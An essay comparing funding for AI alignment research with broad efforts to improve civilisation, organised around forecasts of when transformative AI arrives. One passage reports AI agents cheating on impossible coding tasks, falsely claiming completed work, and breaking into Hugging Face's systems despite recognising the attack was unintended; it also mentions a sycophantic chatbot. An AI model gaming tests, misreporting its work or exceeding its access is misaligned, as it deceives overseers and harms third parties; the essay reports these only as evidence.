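# Improving civilisation or working on AI alignment: how to choose when advanced AI may be decades away

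## The choice and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence may become capable enough to transform civilisation, and many of the people who expect this also think it could go very badly. Some of them research how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Others want to prepare society for such systems by improving its governments, its habits of reasoning, or even its members' intelligence. Which of these deserves people's money and careers depends a good deal on how soon such AI arrives. Slow projects that would be pointless if it were three years away become worth serious consideration if it is thirty years away.

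A hypothetical funder can afford one of three programmes, each starting at the end of 2026. She can pay alignment researchers, who would have results within a year or two. She can pay for a ten-year reform of how governments make decisions, whose main effects would begin around 2037. Or she can fund a 25-year programme to raise human intelligence, which would bring benefits in the early 2050s.

If the AI arrives in 2030, the researchers are easily the best choice, because they have had three years to work, while the reform is a third complete and the intelligence programme has produced some papers. If it arrives in 2042, the reform has had five years to work, and she has a real choice between it and the researchers, because better-run governments might regulate AI developers sensibly or avoid a war over the technology. The intelligence programme is still too late. If it arrives in 2060, all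 three have finished, and the intelligence programme might well be the best choice, since the people it helped could do both alignment research and government better than anyone does now.

She doesn't know which of these worlds she is in, so she has to weigh them. A crude way to do it is to multiply the good a project would do if it finished in time by the probability that it does finish in time. Say the reform would do one and a half times as much good as the alignment research. A funder who gives even odds to the AI arriving after the reform is complete values the reform at 0.75 of the research. A funder who puts those odds at 90% values it at 1.35. They agree about the merits of both projects and still rank them in opposite orders. (The sum leaves out that half a reform may do some good, and that alignment research from 2026 may concern kinds of system that nobody uses in 2060.)

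### Terms

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation as a whole. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers some markers: the AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing ends its makers did not intend), has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks this threshold because most projects need to produce results before it, and those that mature afterwards will probably face heavy disruption.

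A more common term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that matches people across most mental work. People differ widely on how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers see from the valley, which is useful to plan around from a distance but much less useful once they are in the mist and arguing about whether they have entered it.

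AI timelines are estimates of how long it will be until transformative AI arrives. They are best expressed as probability distributions over years, because a single date leaves out too much. Ord's example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of early arrival, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the year by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

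Technical alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Civilisational capacity is a society's general ability to understand its problems, make good decisions and coordinate. A project's lead time is the number of years from its start until it has had most of its effect.

Work on civilisational capacity is usually a broad intervention, and work on alignment is usually a targeted one. The philosopher Nick Beckstead drew this distinction in 2013. *Broad vs. narrow interventions* (Pablo, 2022), a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises it: broad interventions rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail, while targeted (or narrow) ones aim at a more specific effect.

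The entry also pulls apart two things that the word "broad" tends to run together: how many causal paths lead from the action to the benefit, and how many steps each path has. Some writers therefore keep "broad" and "narrow" for the number of paths, and use "direct" and "indirect" for the number of steps. All four combinations exist:

- Handing out bed nets is narrow and direct. Someone delivers a net, a family hangs it up, and it keeps the mosquitoes off.
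- Promoting peace is broad and indirect. It could lower the risk of human extinction in countless ways, each through a long sequence of events.
- Raising human intelligence only so that the beneficiaries can solve alignment is narrow and indirect. There is one path, and it runs through biology, childhood, schooling and a research career.
- Opening a good forecasting service to every ministry is broad and direct. Health officials, diplomats and the treasury each read a forecast and take a better decision that week.

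Having many paths protects against not knowing which problem will turn out to be the important one, while having many steps mostly adds delay. So the objection "this is too slow" applies to indirect work, but not to a broad programme whose paths are short.

### What "long" means now

Timelines to advanced AI that count as "long" are now much shorter than they used to be. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, found that forecasts from industry leaders and traditional sceptics now fall within a window of about three to twenty years. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with short timelines thought human-level AI might come in ten or twenty years. People with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next thirty, and concluded that preparing for it was a waste of effort. The burden of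 proof then lay with those who thought advanced AI might come soon. Toner recalls a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% that advanced AI would exist by 2036.

Sceptics today often give the date for advanced AI that enthusiasts gave ten years ago. Forecasts on the public forecasting site Metaculus have moved in the same direction. Ord cites a graph in which the average forecast there fell from about fifty years away to about five over five years.

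On the forum thread *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a reader objected that timelines have shortened only among the people Toner knows in technology circles. The reader wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, and they laughed. The objection is fair about whose opinions the essay covers, but it is weaker as evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, since the physicists were reacting to a question about their own jobs and nobody asked them for a probability. However, some careful forecasts do fall outside Toner's window.

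### The spread of forecasts in late 2026

The nearest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its members revised their forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also moved his estimate closer this autumn, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). The farthest dates come from a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting events), reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute).

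| Forecaster (2026) | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, list of AGI questions, July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
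| Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, cited by Ord | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, April–May | AGI on a demanding definition | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Ord's own median for transformative AI, 2038, lies between the last two rows and the rest.

Some of this spread reflects disagreement about the world, and some arises because people are answering different questions. The expert panel sets a high bar, which Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), describes as AI that outdoes the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, in which the investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody will be able to judge whether he was right.

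The median year of 2050 given by the panel's experts also assumes that AGI will exist before 2100, to which they gave a median chance of 80%. (The superforecasters said 2047.) Roughly combining these figures gives the typical expert about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is a later forecast than the year alone suggests. An arrival several decades away is therefore still a mainstream expectation among people whom a research institute recruited for their expertise or track record.

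The AI Futures forecasts instead assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. They have also changed quickly. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates only slightly earlier, and estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

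Then, in early November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of how much the developer Anthropic's AI systems are speeding up its research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eli Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. Lifland's median forecast for the automated researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

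This is serious evidence, but a three-year jump based mostly on one report is also a reason for caution. Lifland and colleagues say that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. Outsiders also can't check all of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold back further acceleration, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz thinks the update is in the right direction but a little too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asks "time until what?", since the date when a system exists may differ from the date when it changes the physical world, and from the point after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome. The funder's deadline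 is the last of these.

The best case against the early dates is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which the technologist Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. He finds that the systems manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results would predict. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures of the same quality. METR's report concerns only Anthropic, so both findings could be true of the companies they cover.

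Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. This counts somewhat against the panel's forecast of 2050, since the panel is made up of experts and superforecasters, but a person can misjudge the next eighteen months of progress and still be right that the last stretch to transformative AI is long.

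The ten-year reform would finish after the earlier forecast dates for advanced AI and before the later ones, so its value depends heavily on which forecasts the funder believes. The 25-year programme would finish at about the panel's median, the latest date in the table. It would finish in time only if advanced AI arrives late even by cautious standards or somebody slows AI down.

### Four positions

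Some people would build society's general capacity first. They think nobody can foresee the decisive problems of a distant decade, so the best preparation is a society that understands and coordinates better. People who would work on alignment directly answer that this problem can already be foreseen, and that good government will not protect anyone if no one knows how to make a very capable system do what its makers intend. Advocates of human intelligence amplification, which means raising cognitive ability through methods such as embryo selection, gene editing or brain implants, suspect that alignment is too hard for the people now working on it and want to produce more capable people. Others would use AI to improve how societies think and decide, with tools for forecasting, checking claims or negotiating that might be ready within years.

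Their disagreement depends partly on when advanced AI will arrive, though less simply than the funder's arithmetic implies. A person can think late arrival more likely and still plan for an early one, because the world would be least prepared for it. Even if they agreed on the date, they could still disagree about whether a society that reasons better would handle AI more safely or just build it sooner, whether anyone can deliberately improve governments within ten years, and whether tools for reasoning and coordination that work in trials would go on to change anything that matters. The date may also be changeable. If governments or companies can slow AI development, a short timeline becomes a longer one, and slow programmes become feasible again.

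## The case for building general capacity first

The case for building general capacity first begins with how little anyone can know about a distant problem. *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013) contrasts work on specific pivotal challenges with work on humanity's capacity to meet many possible ones. Building general capacity looks better the less people trust their guesses about which challenges will be pivotal.

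### The argument from ignorance

Beckstead's dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), describes a man in 1500 who reads a novel in which people use telephones and decides that he wants future people to communicate quickly over long distances. He knows almost nothing about telephones, so sketching designs for one would waste his time. Beckstead thinks he would do better to become a teacher, or to fight the political and religious threats to science, so that later generations can invent the telephone.

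Pablo sets this beside two similar stories. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows nothing of game theory, computation or most of modern economics, physics and biology. This altruist would almost certainly be wrong about which concrete issue will matter most in a few centuries, but he might correctly guess that peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and mutually beneficial institutions will matter. The essayist Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who decides that preventing the destruction of humanity is the most important task, and so spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. He would have helped more by working, investing or making scientific discoveries, because economic growth eventually paid for vaccines and space programmes.

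According to Buhler (2025), in *A summary of Tomasik's Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik argues that we can't ignore unforeseeable effects and count only what the data support, because we aren't entitled to assume that the good and bad ones cancel out. In the original essay, *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), Tomasik suggests looking for actions that seem likely to do good across many scenarios. The hypothetical funder's reform of government is a natural candidate, because it could help whether the crisis of 2042 is a misaligned AI, a war over computer chips, or something nobody has foreseen.

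### Ord's reply

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks (risks of human extinction or of some comparably permanent ruin), Ord replies that comparisons with earlier centuries may mislead. As Pablo summarises him, most existential risk now comes from technologies that people have developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. People can identify these technologies and work on them, which nobody in 1500 or 1800 could do. (Ord also argues from how little money targeted work receives, which is part of the case for working on alignment directly.)

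Beckstead wrote the telephone story for a different purpose, to suggest how people might pursue infinitely good outcomes if such things are possible. He lists three conditions for applying it: future people will want the thing, they will be vastly better at producing it, and there is no very effective way to work on it directly today.

Alignment meets the first condition, since nearly everyone who builds an AI system wants it to do what they intend. It probably meets the second as well, because researchers in 2040 will have more relevant systems to study. Ord's reply is persuasive on the third because, unlike the man with the novel, who had no telephone to take apart, alignment researchers today can run experiments on highly capable AI systems.

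The telephone story also depends on delay doing little harm. People would have kept writing letters if the telephone had arrived fifty years later, but a solution to alignment that arrives a year after the first AI that could take over may be too late for anyone to use. Leaving the problem to people who will know more is therefore good advice only if those people come before such an AI does.

Ord is right that the analogies are too pessimistic about AI. They also span centuries, while the funder is planning for the next ten to thirty-five years. Branwen's Englishman also believed he had identified the threat, though on much worse evidence than anyone has about AI. But even a funder who is right about the threat can be wrong about which kinds of system will matter, who will build them, and whether the obstacle will be technical or political. The further off transformative AI is, the more of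 this she has to guess.

Branwen's alternative also has a problem, since an action isn't safe just because it is broad. The growth that his Englishman would have helped along led to vaccines, but also to the technologies that worry Ord.

### When an hour of work is worth most

Ord himself had earlier made a careful case for building up resources before doing specific research. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asks how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. He considers five effects:

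- Nearsightedness is a reason to wait. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may discover that AI was not the main danger, that a different part of AI mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy would have been a better use of the time.
- Course setting means working out whether an effort is heading in the right direction and turning it if not. The earlier this happens, the less effort people waste.
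- Self-improvement covers education, better organisation and political influence, as long as the gain lasts and takes little upkeep. People go to university early in their careers because they then have longer to use what they learned.
- Growth is work that increases the amount of work available later. Money that earns a few per cent a year in real terms buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thinks an early hour spent on building a movement could well yield a hundred later hours, at least until the movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest. He warns that growing too quickly could change a movement's values or make it collapse.
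- Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps that people have to take in order. Builders can't start on the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they have built the ninth, however many of them there are, and some research may be like this.

Course setting, self-improvement and growth all favour building capacity early. Serial depth favours starting the research itself early, which supports alignment work. Ord was least certain about serial depth, because his examples from business covered a couple of years at most. He added that general-purpose resources such as money, advocates and influence are least affected by nearsightedness, since their owners can decide later how to use them.

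Ord then offers two guesses. He thinks it "quite plausible" that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and also quite plausible that work on growth or on finding a better direction produces ten times as much value. He doesn't state precisely what the second figure is a multiple of. If both figures are multiples of an hour of later research, an hour of building capacity is worth over a hundred hours of research today. That is a very large ratio to base on two guesses without data. Ord says that quantitative models might help.

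The argument also depended on when advanced AI would arrive. In 2014 Ord was working from a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave the same chance by 2050. He therefore thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He expected the best career advice to change as the date approached, from movement building, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work. His median for transformative AI is now 2038, twelve years away. By his reasoning, much of the labour that should have gone into building capacity in 2014 should now go into direct work. A funder who still expects transformative AI around 2050 can apply the original argument largely unchanged.

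The case for building capacity also depends on whose capacity is growing. Ord mostly discusses the skills, money and influence of people who already want to reduce existential risk, and who can therefore use these resources on whatever the final problem turns out to be. If a whole society improves, its members will use their new abilities for their own purposes. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, make a similar distinction between investing money for future altruists to spend and speeding up economic growth, which they call the less discriminate way of transferring resources to the future. They find it very plausible that more long-term saving by philanthropists would be an improvement. They are unconvinced by growth because they expect welfare on Earth to level off eventually, so faster growth would mostly get people to the same level sooner. Ord's factors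 therefore support training people and saving money more directly than they support reforming a country's schools.

There are reasons to do some research early even if Ord is right. A reader replied to him in 2014 that a movement that only discusses research attracts people who like discussing it, and that doing interesting research would attract people who want to do research themselves. The reader added that concrete work teaches things that planning doesn't, and that a movement may break up before it uses the capacity it has built. Ord had already allowed for early research that helps to establish whether a risk is credible, wins academic respect for the field, or makes it easier to raise funds, which he counted as further ways of setting a course or growing.

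In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who curates posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, reshared Ord's essay and asked how its advice had held up. His poll asked whether the community should have invested more in its own growth over the previous decade, at the expense of research. Mjreard leaned towards yes, arguing that the community still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand, but hesitated to criticise a marked success with much confidence. Ulf Graf also thought more growth might have been worthwhile. Clara Torres Latorre said her answer mostly reflected her view that people with short AI timelines dominate the discussion too much. These three comments record opinions, but they can't show what more investment in growth would have achieved, and all came from people the community had already recruited.

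### Why survival may not be enough

If alignment succeeds, how well things go will still depend on who directs the AI systems and what those people want. This is the most important reason to care about institutions apart from their effect on safety. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives a general version of this argument.

Their target is a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed. According to Maxipok, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi object that this counts only one of two ways to improve the future. They compare an action with a baseline in which the funder simply wastes her money:

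Gain in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under the baseline and under the action. K₀ and K₁ are how good the future would be, on average, if humanity avoids catastrophe. The formula counts a catastrophe as worth zero. The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making a surviving civilisation better.

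Reducing extinction risk can conflict with improving civilisation's trajectory. In one of MacAskill and Assadi's examples, advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of human extinction this century, which a strong world government would eliminate. But the government would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce diversity, making civilisation 5% worse at every future time. If a surviving civilisation without the government is worth 100, founding it gains 1 by preventing extinction and loses 5 by worsening the trajectory, for an expected net loss of 4. A follower of Maxipok would found it anyway. MacAskill and Assadi invented these numbers, so the example shows that the rule can go wrong, but not how often.

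Bostrom argues that likely futures fall into two groups, very good and very bad, with little in between. He suggests that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. If so, there is little left to improve once humanity has survived, and better institutions matter only because they help it survive.

This is the main disagreement between people who value institutions for their own sake and people who value them as a means to safety. In a sophisticated version of Bostrom's view, people who become extremely rich run out of selfish things to buy, so even a weak desire to do good would direct most of their resources. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no such limit, for instance when many people each want to be the richest. People may also have strong moral desires for the wrong things, such as filling the cosmos with temples to their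 god. An immortal dictator might find out what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid arguments that could change his mind.

MacAskill and Assadi consider two other defences. The first is that value has a ceiling which any decent future nearly reaches. A hundred billion free and happy people living in peace does sound close to ideal, but they find it much less plausible that badness has a floor, so futures that contain great suffering could still differ enormously. The second is that the best uses of resources are over a thousand times better than almost anything else people are likely to do with them, so every future short of the best is worth roughly nothing. They are agnostic about this, but point out that different groups could divide up the resources of space. If only some groups used their share well, the total value could be anywhere between worthless and ideal.

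Survival leaves a lot undecided unless nearly all survivors reach the same outcome, and confidence that they will seems hard to justify. But it doesn't yet follow that anyone today can influence which outcome they reach.

### Lock-in

MacAskill and Assadi rely on the idea of lock-in, which happens when a civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord makes the underlying point that if a society has several possible long-term equilibria, early actions may change which one it ends up in.

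This could happen if AGI enforced a constitution. Human regimes decay partly because rulers die and their successors want something else. Digital enforcers could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and compare themselves with the original version to check that their goals had not drifted. It could also happen if people settled space. If a group that holds a star system can defend it against much stronger attackers, the first division of territory might last indefinitely. In *How to make the future better* (2025), MacAskill describes a nearer danger, in which a country or company grabs resources within the solar system and turns a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority without fighting anyone.

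MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, but the case for institutions holds even if the estimate is somewhat off, as long as the state of the world shortly before lock-in affects what becomes permanent. They imagine a dictator who secures power for only ten years, uses that time to find ways to hold on for another twenty, and then obtains AGI within those twenty years, which makes his rule permanent. On this view, whether the most powerful countries are still democracies when AGI arrives could matter for as long as civilisation lasts. Alignment doesn't remove the problem and could make it worse, since an AI that reliably follows instructions would be very useful to the dictator.

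MacAskill and Assadi suggest three fairly targeted projects: clauses that force governments to reauthorise major treaties, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and institutions for governing AGI in which no country or company predominates. They also suggest encouraging moral reflection before any lock-in, which is much broader. So a funder could accept their whole argument and still prefer a campaign about treaties to a general reform of government.

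Beckstead thinks that guessing at specific ways to improve the long-run trajectory would be less effective than building general capacity, because there are so many possibilities and their significance is often unpredictable. Nobody could have foreseen the lasting effects of the life of Jesus. It was clear that the US Constitution could have lasting effects, but hard to specify beforehand which measures would be best. He therefore sees promise in indirect work, such as improving education, science, political systems and the moral upbringing of children. But he says that nobody knows how broad or narrow the best ways of shaping the future are, and this is still a fair description.

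### Do the effects last?

The main objection is that over a long enough time, improvements to values and institutions stop making a difference in expectation, as do even world wars and global dictatorships. Greaves and Tarsney observe that extinction has an obvious mechanism that makes it permanent, while cultural and institutional improvements have no clear equivalent. The field is also crowded, because enormous numbers of talented people have spent thousands of years trying to change values and institutions in hundreds of competing directions. Any estimate of what one more person could achieve depends on very subjective probabilities. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that it may be wise to start fairly confident that a given choice hardly affects the long-term outcome, and to let weak evidence change this only slightly. They end up very uncertain about work on values and institutions, but not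 opposed to it.

A related objection is that the far future is hard to predict. Tarsney says in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that there is essentially no empirical evidence that people can make interesting and accurate predictions more than a century ahead, and quite a lot of evidence that they predict social change poorly even over a few years. Davidmanheim (2025) says in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that most attempts to improve the long-term future would probably help in some plausible futures and do harm in others.

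This also weakens the argument from ignorance. If nobody can foresee the decisive problem, it is hard to be sure that a stronger government will help with it. Such a government might regulate AI developers well, or AI might make its rule permanent. Tomasik's advice to choose what is good across many scenarios is sensible, but following it requires knowing enough about those scenarios to recognise what would be good in them.

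Readers replied to Davidmanheim that AI could change the historical pattern. Derek Shiller argued that past attempts failed to last because people's goals drifted and outside events interfered, and that technology may make self-perpetuating institutions possible. tylermjohn suggested that powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals could predictably determine what happens. Davidmanheim answered that alignment researchers are trying to give powerful agents well-understood goals, so this is an argument for alignment. He has a point about the agents, but somebody still has to choose the goals, and that choice depends on institutions.

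MacAskill and Assadi also show that the washing-out objection is a problem for people who favour alignment for the sake of the very long run. If everything except the end of civilisation washes out, the right aim is to keep some civilisation of human origin going. An AI that killed everyone and carried on by itself would count as such a civilisation, so alignment would no longer be a priority either. One can still favour alignment for the sake of people alive today, but then the argument is no longer about effects over millions of years.

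If the funder's reform finishes in 2037 and transformative AI arrives in 2042, the reform itself has to last only five years, rather than millions, and improve a few decisions at the end of that time. Greaves and Tarsney accept that this indirect route is plausible. Better education could produce more informed voters and more capable officials, and better forecasting could give earlier warning of when advanced AI will arrive and who will build it. They warn that many such goals already receive so much attention that extra effort might achieve little, but they single out long-term forecasting as quite neglected. That gives the funder a reason to pay for forecasters before schools, since most pupils wouldn't be in positions of responsibility until the 2050s.

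## The case for working on alignment directly

Good forecasts and well-run governments could help people decide when to build a very capable AI and who should build it, but people would still need to learn how to make it do what its makers intend. Supporters of working on alignment directly also argue that most of what anyone can do for the distant future depends on how advanced AI turns out, that alignment gets very little money compared with efforts to improve society in general, and that some research takes decades however many people work on it.

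### Whether anyone needs to solve it

A superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Humanity can avoid being destroyed by a misaligned one if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, or if somebody works out how to build one safely and everybody who builds one does it that way. Both routes need good institutions, but the second also needs technical knowledge, because a government can't require precautions that nobody has invented.

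Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, thinks that people who reason like this have their priorities wrong. He sees AI safety as an institutional task that never ends. He argues that alignment would be enough only if the combined effects of many AI systems on society never added up to a catastrophe, and if the people in control of those systems were reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubts both. Unless one coalition monopolises advanced AI, which he considers unlikely, he expects the technology to spread until some of its owners are reckless or malicious. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which almost always does what its users want, whether that is generating electricity or destroying cities, yet still leaves the world in danger of nuclear war.

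In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Casper called himself "anti-timelines". He expects the yearly risk of extinction to peak fairly low and then decline slowly, so surviving any particular decade wouldn't show that humanity was safe. If Casper is right, the hypothetical funder has no deadline, and a government reform finished in 2037 would still be useful even if transformative AI arrives in 2030.

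He also told Shapira that recent failures had mundane causes. His examples were a version of ChatGPT that flattered users to a dangerous degree, and the chatbot Grok praising Hitler and undressing people in photographs on request. He thinks that by the end of 2023 researchers knew how to prevent all three. For every catastrophe from a well-meaning developer who follows best practice, he expects ten or a hundred from people who ignore it or want to do harm.

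When Casper made this case in an essay, readers objected that technical work is still needed. One, an alignment researcher, said hardly anyone in the field believes alignment is sufficient, and compared the situation to research on dangerous viruses. The researcher argued that better containment is still worth developing even though some laboratories work without adequate containment. Some people should invent it, others should get laboratories to use it, and others should argue against doing the riskiest research at all. Casper replied that he doesn't oppose alignment solutions. He was addressing the leading AI companies and their allies, who he thinks give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies.

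Another reader doubted that the institutional task is endless, arguing that within a few decades systems much smarter than people will either have displaced humanity or have made most of today's coordination problems easy. The claim about coordination seems too hopeful, since greater intelligence helps people coordinate only if whoever controls it wants them to.

Casper's more basic disagreement is about the state of the technology. He told his critics that alignment methods are more likely than not good enough already. Evidence from 2026 counts against this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging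 Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that agents recognised that their developers hadn't intended the attack and carried on anyway. Casper could fairly reply that better containment might have stopped them, but a developer with good alignment methods wouldn't have needed containment to prevent the attack.

Casper still does technical work, spending about half his time on safeguards that keep working after someone downloads a model and tampers with it. But he would halt research on making superintelligent systems serve their creators' goals, partly because he thinks it could hasten dangerous AI and worsen misuse.

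Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, disputes the necessity argument on different grounds, arguing that alignment cannot be solved once and for all. Human values conflict and change, and AI systems may change them too. Even with a fixed target, proving that a system always meets it is computationally intractable for ordinary neural networks and impossible in general for more expressive designs. Agents that behave well individually can also behave badly together. In one experiment Großmann cites, organisations of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics.

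The impossibility results are weaker than they sound, because they concern the worst case. They rule out a general procedure for certifying every system, but a developer needs good evidence about one. Großmann accepts that restricted problems may be solvable and that alignment research has value. The point about groups of agents is a stronger objection, since aligning each model separately could still leave a group of them unsafe. But that is a reason to study groups of agents too, which is technical work as well.

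The necessity argument therefore still holds, but it shows only that someone must do alignment research before anyone builds a superintelligence, which is less than its supporters often want. Whether the funder should pay for that research in 2026 depends on what else she could do and how much others will do later.

### The funnel

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for putting AI ahead of general good works. He reasoned that if machine superintelligence is largely inevitable, almost all of our effects on the far future must come through our effects on how it develops. Someone had told him that donating to the Against Malaria Foundation would, through ripple effects, do more to improve how superintelligence develops than working on AI risk directly. He found this implausible, but admitted that people understand ripple effects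 poorly, including those of MIRI's own research.

A healthier population changes the economy, politics and science in many ways. But if superintelligence will reshape all of these, the argument goes, only the changes that affect how people build it will still matter much afterwards. Most of the changes won't affect how people build it, and some of those that do may be harmful.

The funnel's width depends on what happens once superintelligence exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, described the future in the same discussion as a pass-or-fail test in which either someone builds a stable, well-intentioned AI that can improve itself, or something happens first that permanently prevents it. If he is right, very little else matters. Beckstead replied that a more decentralised world, with markets and democracies still operating, was also plausible. His examples were a future society that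 divides its resources according to existing wealth, so that people who would use them well get too little, and a constitution that treats some groups unfairly and needs such a large majority to amend that nobody ever does. Muehlhauser had first written that a superintelligence in sole control was largely inevitable, but dropped the "sole control" part when a reader challenged it.

Even if the funnel is very narrow, alignment research isn't necessarily the best choice, because institutions affect AI too. A government's decisions about regulation, secrecy or war influence who builds superintelligence and how carefully. Yudkowsky himself put some effort into an organisation that teaches people to reason better, because he had found that a shortage of good reasoners was limiting work on existential risk. He stressed that its leaders intended to help with that work and weren't relying on a lucky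 side effect.

The funnel is a good argument against funding malaria nets as a way to make superintelligence go better, but a weak one against funding a better AI regulator. The funder's ten-year reform falls somewhere between the two. She should judge it by the few decisions about AI that it might improve, and give little weight to any improvement in transport policy.

### How much the money gap shows

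According to Pablo, Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones. He concluded that even people who disagree about the merits of the two should favour targeted work because it is so much more neglected.

The claim dates from 2020, and spending on alignment has surely grown since. The current total depends on whether one counts what AI companies spend on making their products behave as intended, but the gap is so large that the exact figure hardly matters. The world spends on the order of $5 trillion a year on education alone. That is 10,000 times the spending on alignment if alignment receives $500 million a year, and 1,000 times if it receives $5 billion.

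A simple model shows why such a ratio might matter. Suppose that each doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount of good, because people take the best opportunities first. The good done by one more dollar is then

k / S

where S is what the field already receives and k measures how much good each proportional increase does. If education receives 10,000 times as much as alignment, the next dollar does more good in alignment unless k is over 10,000 times larger for education. Ord's conclusion follows if this model is roughly right and k doesn't differ that much.

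The model may not settle the matter, because its ratio describes a whole field and donors fund particular projects. Most education spending pays for teachers and buildings, so the total is a poor guide to the value of one more dollar for a neglected project such as long-term forecasting, which is also a broad way to improve civilisation. The funder should compare the specific reform she is considering with a specific research group.

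Alignment may also be short of researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck and that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. This suggests that another good researcher would find plenty to do. More money wouldn't necessarily produce more good researchers, at least not quickly.

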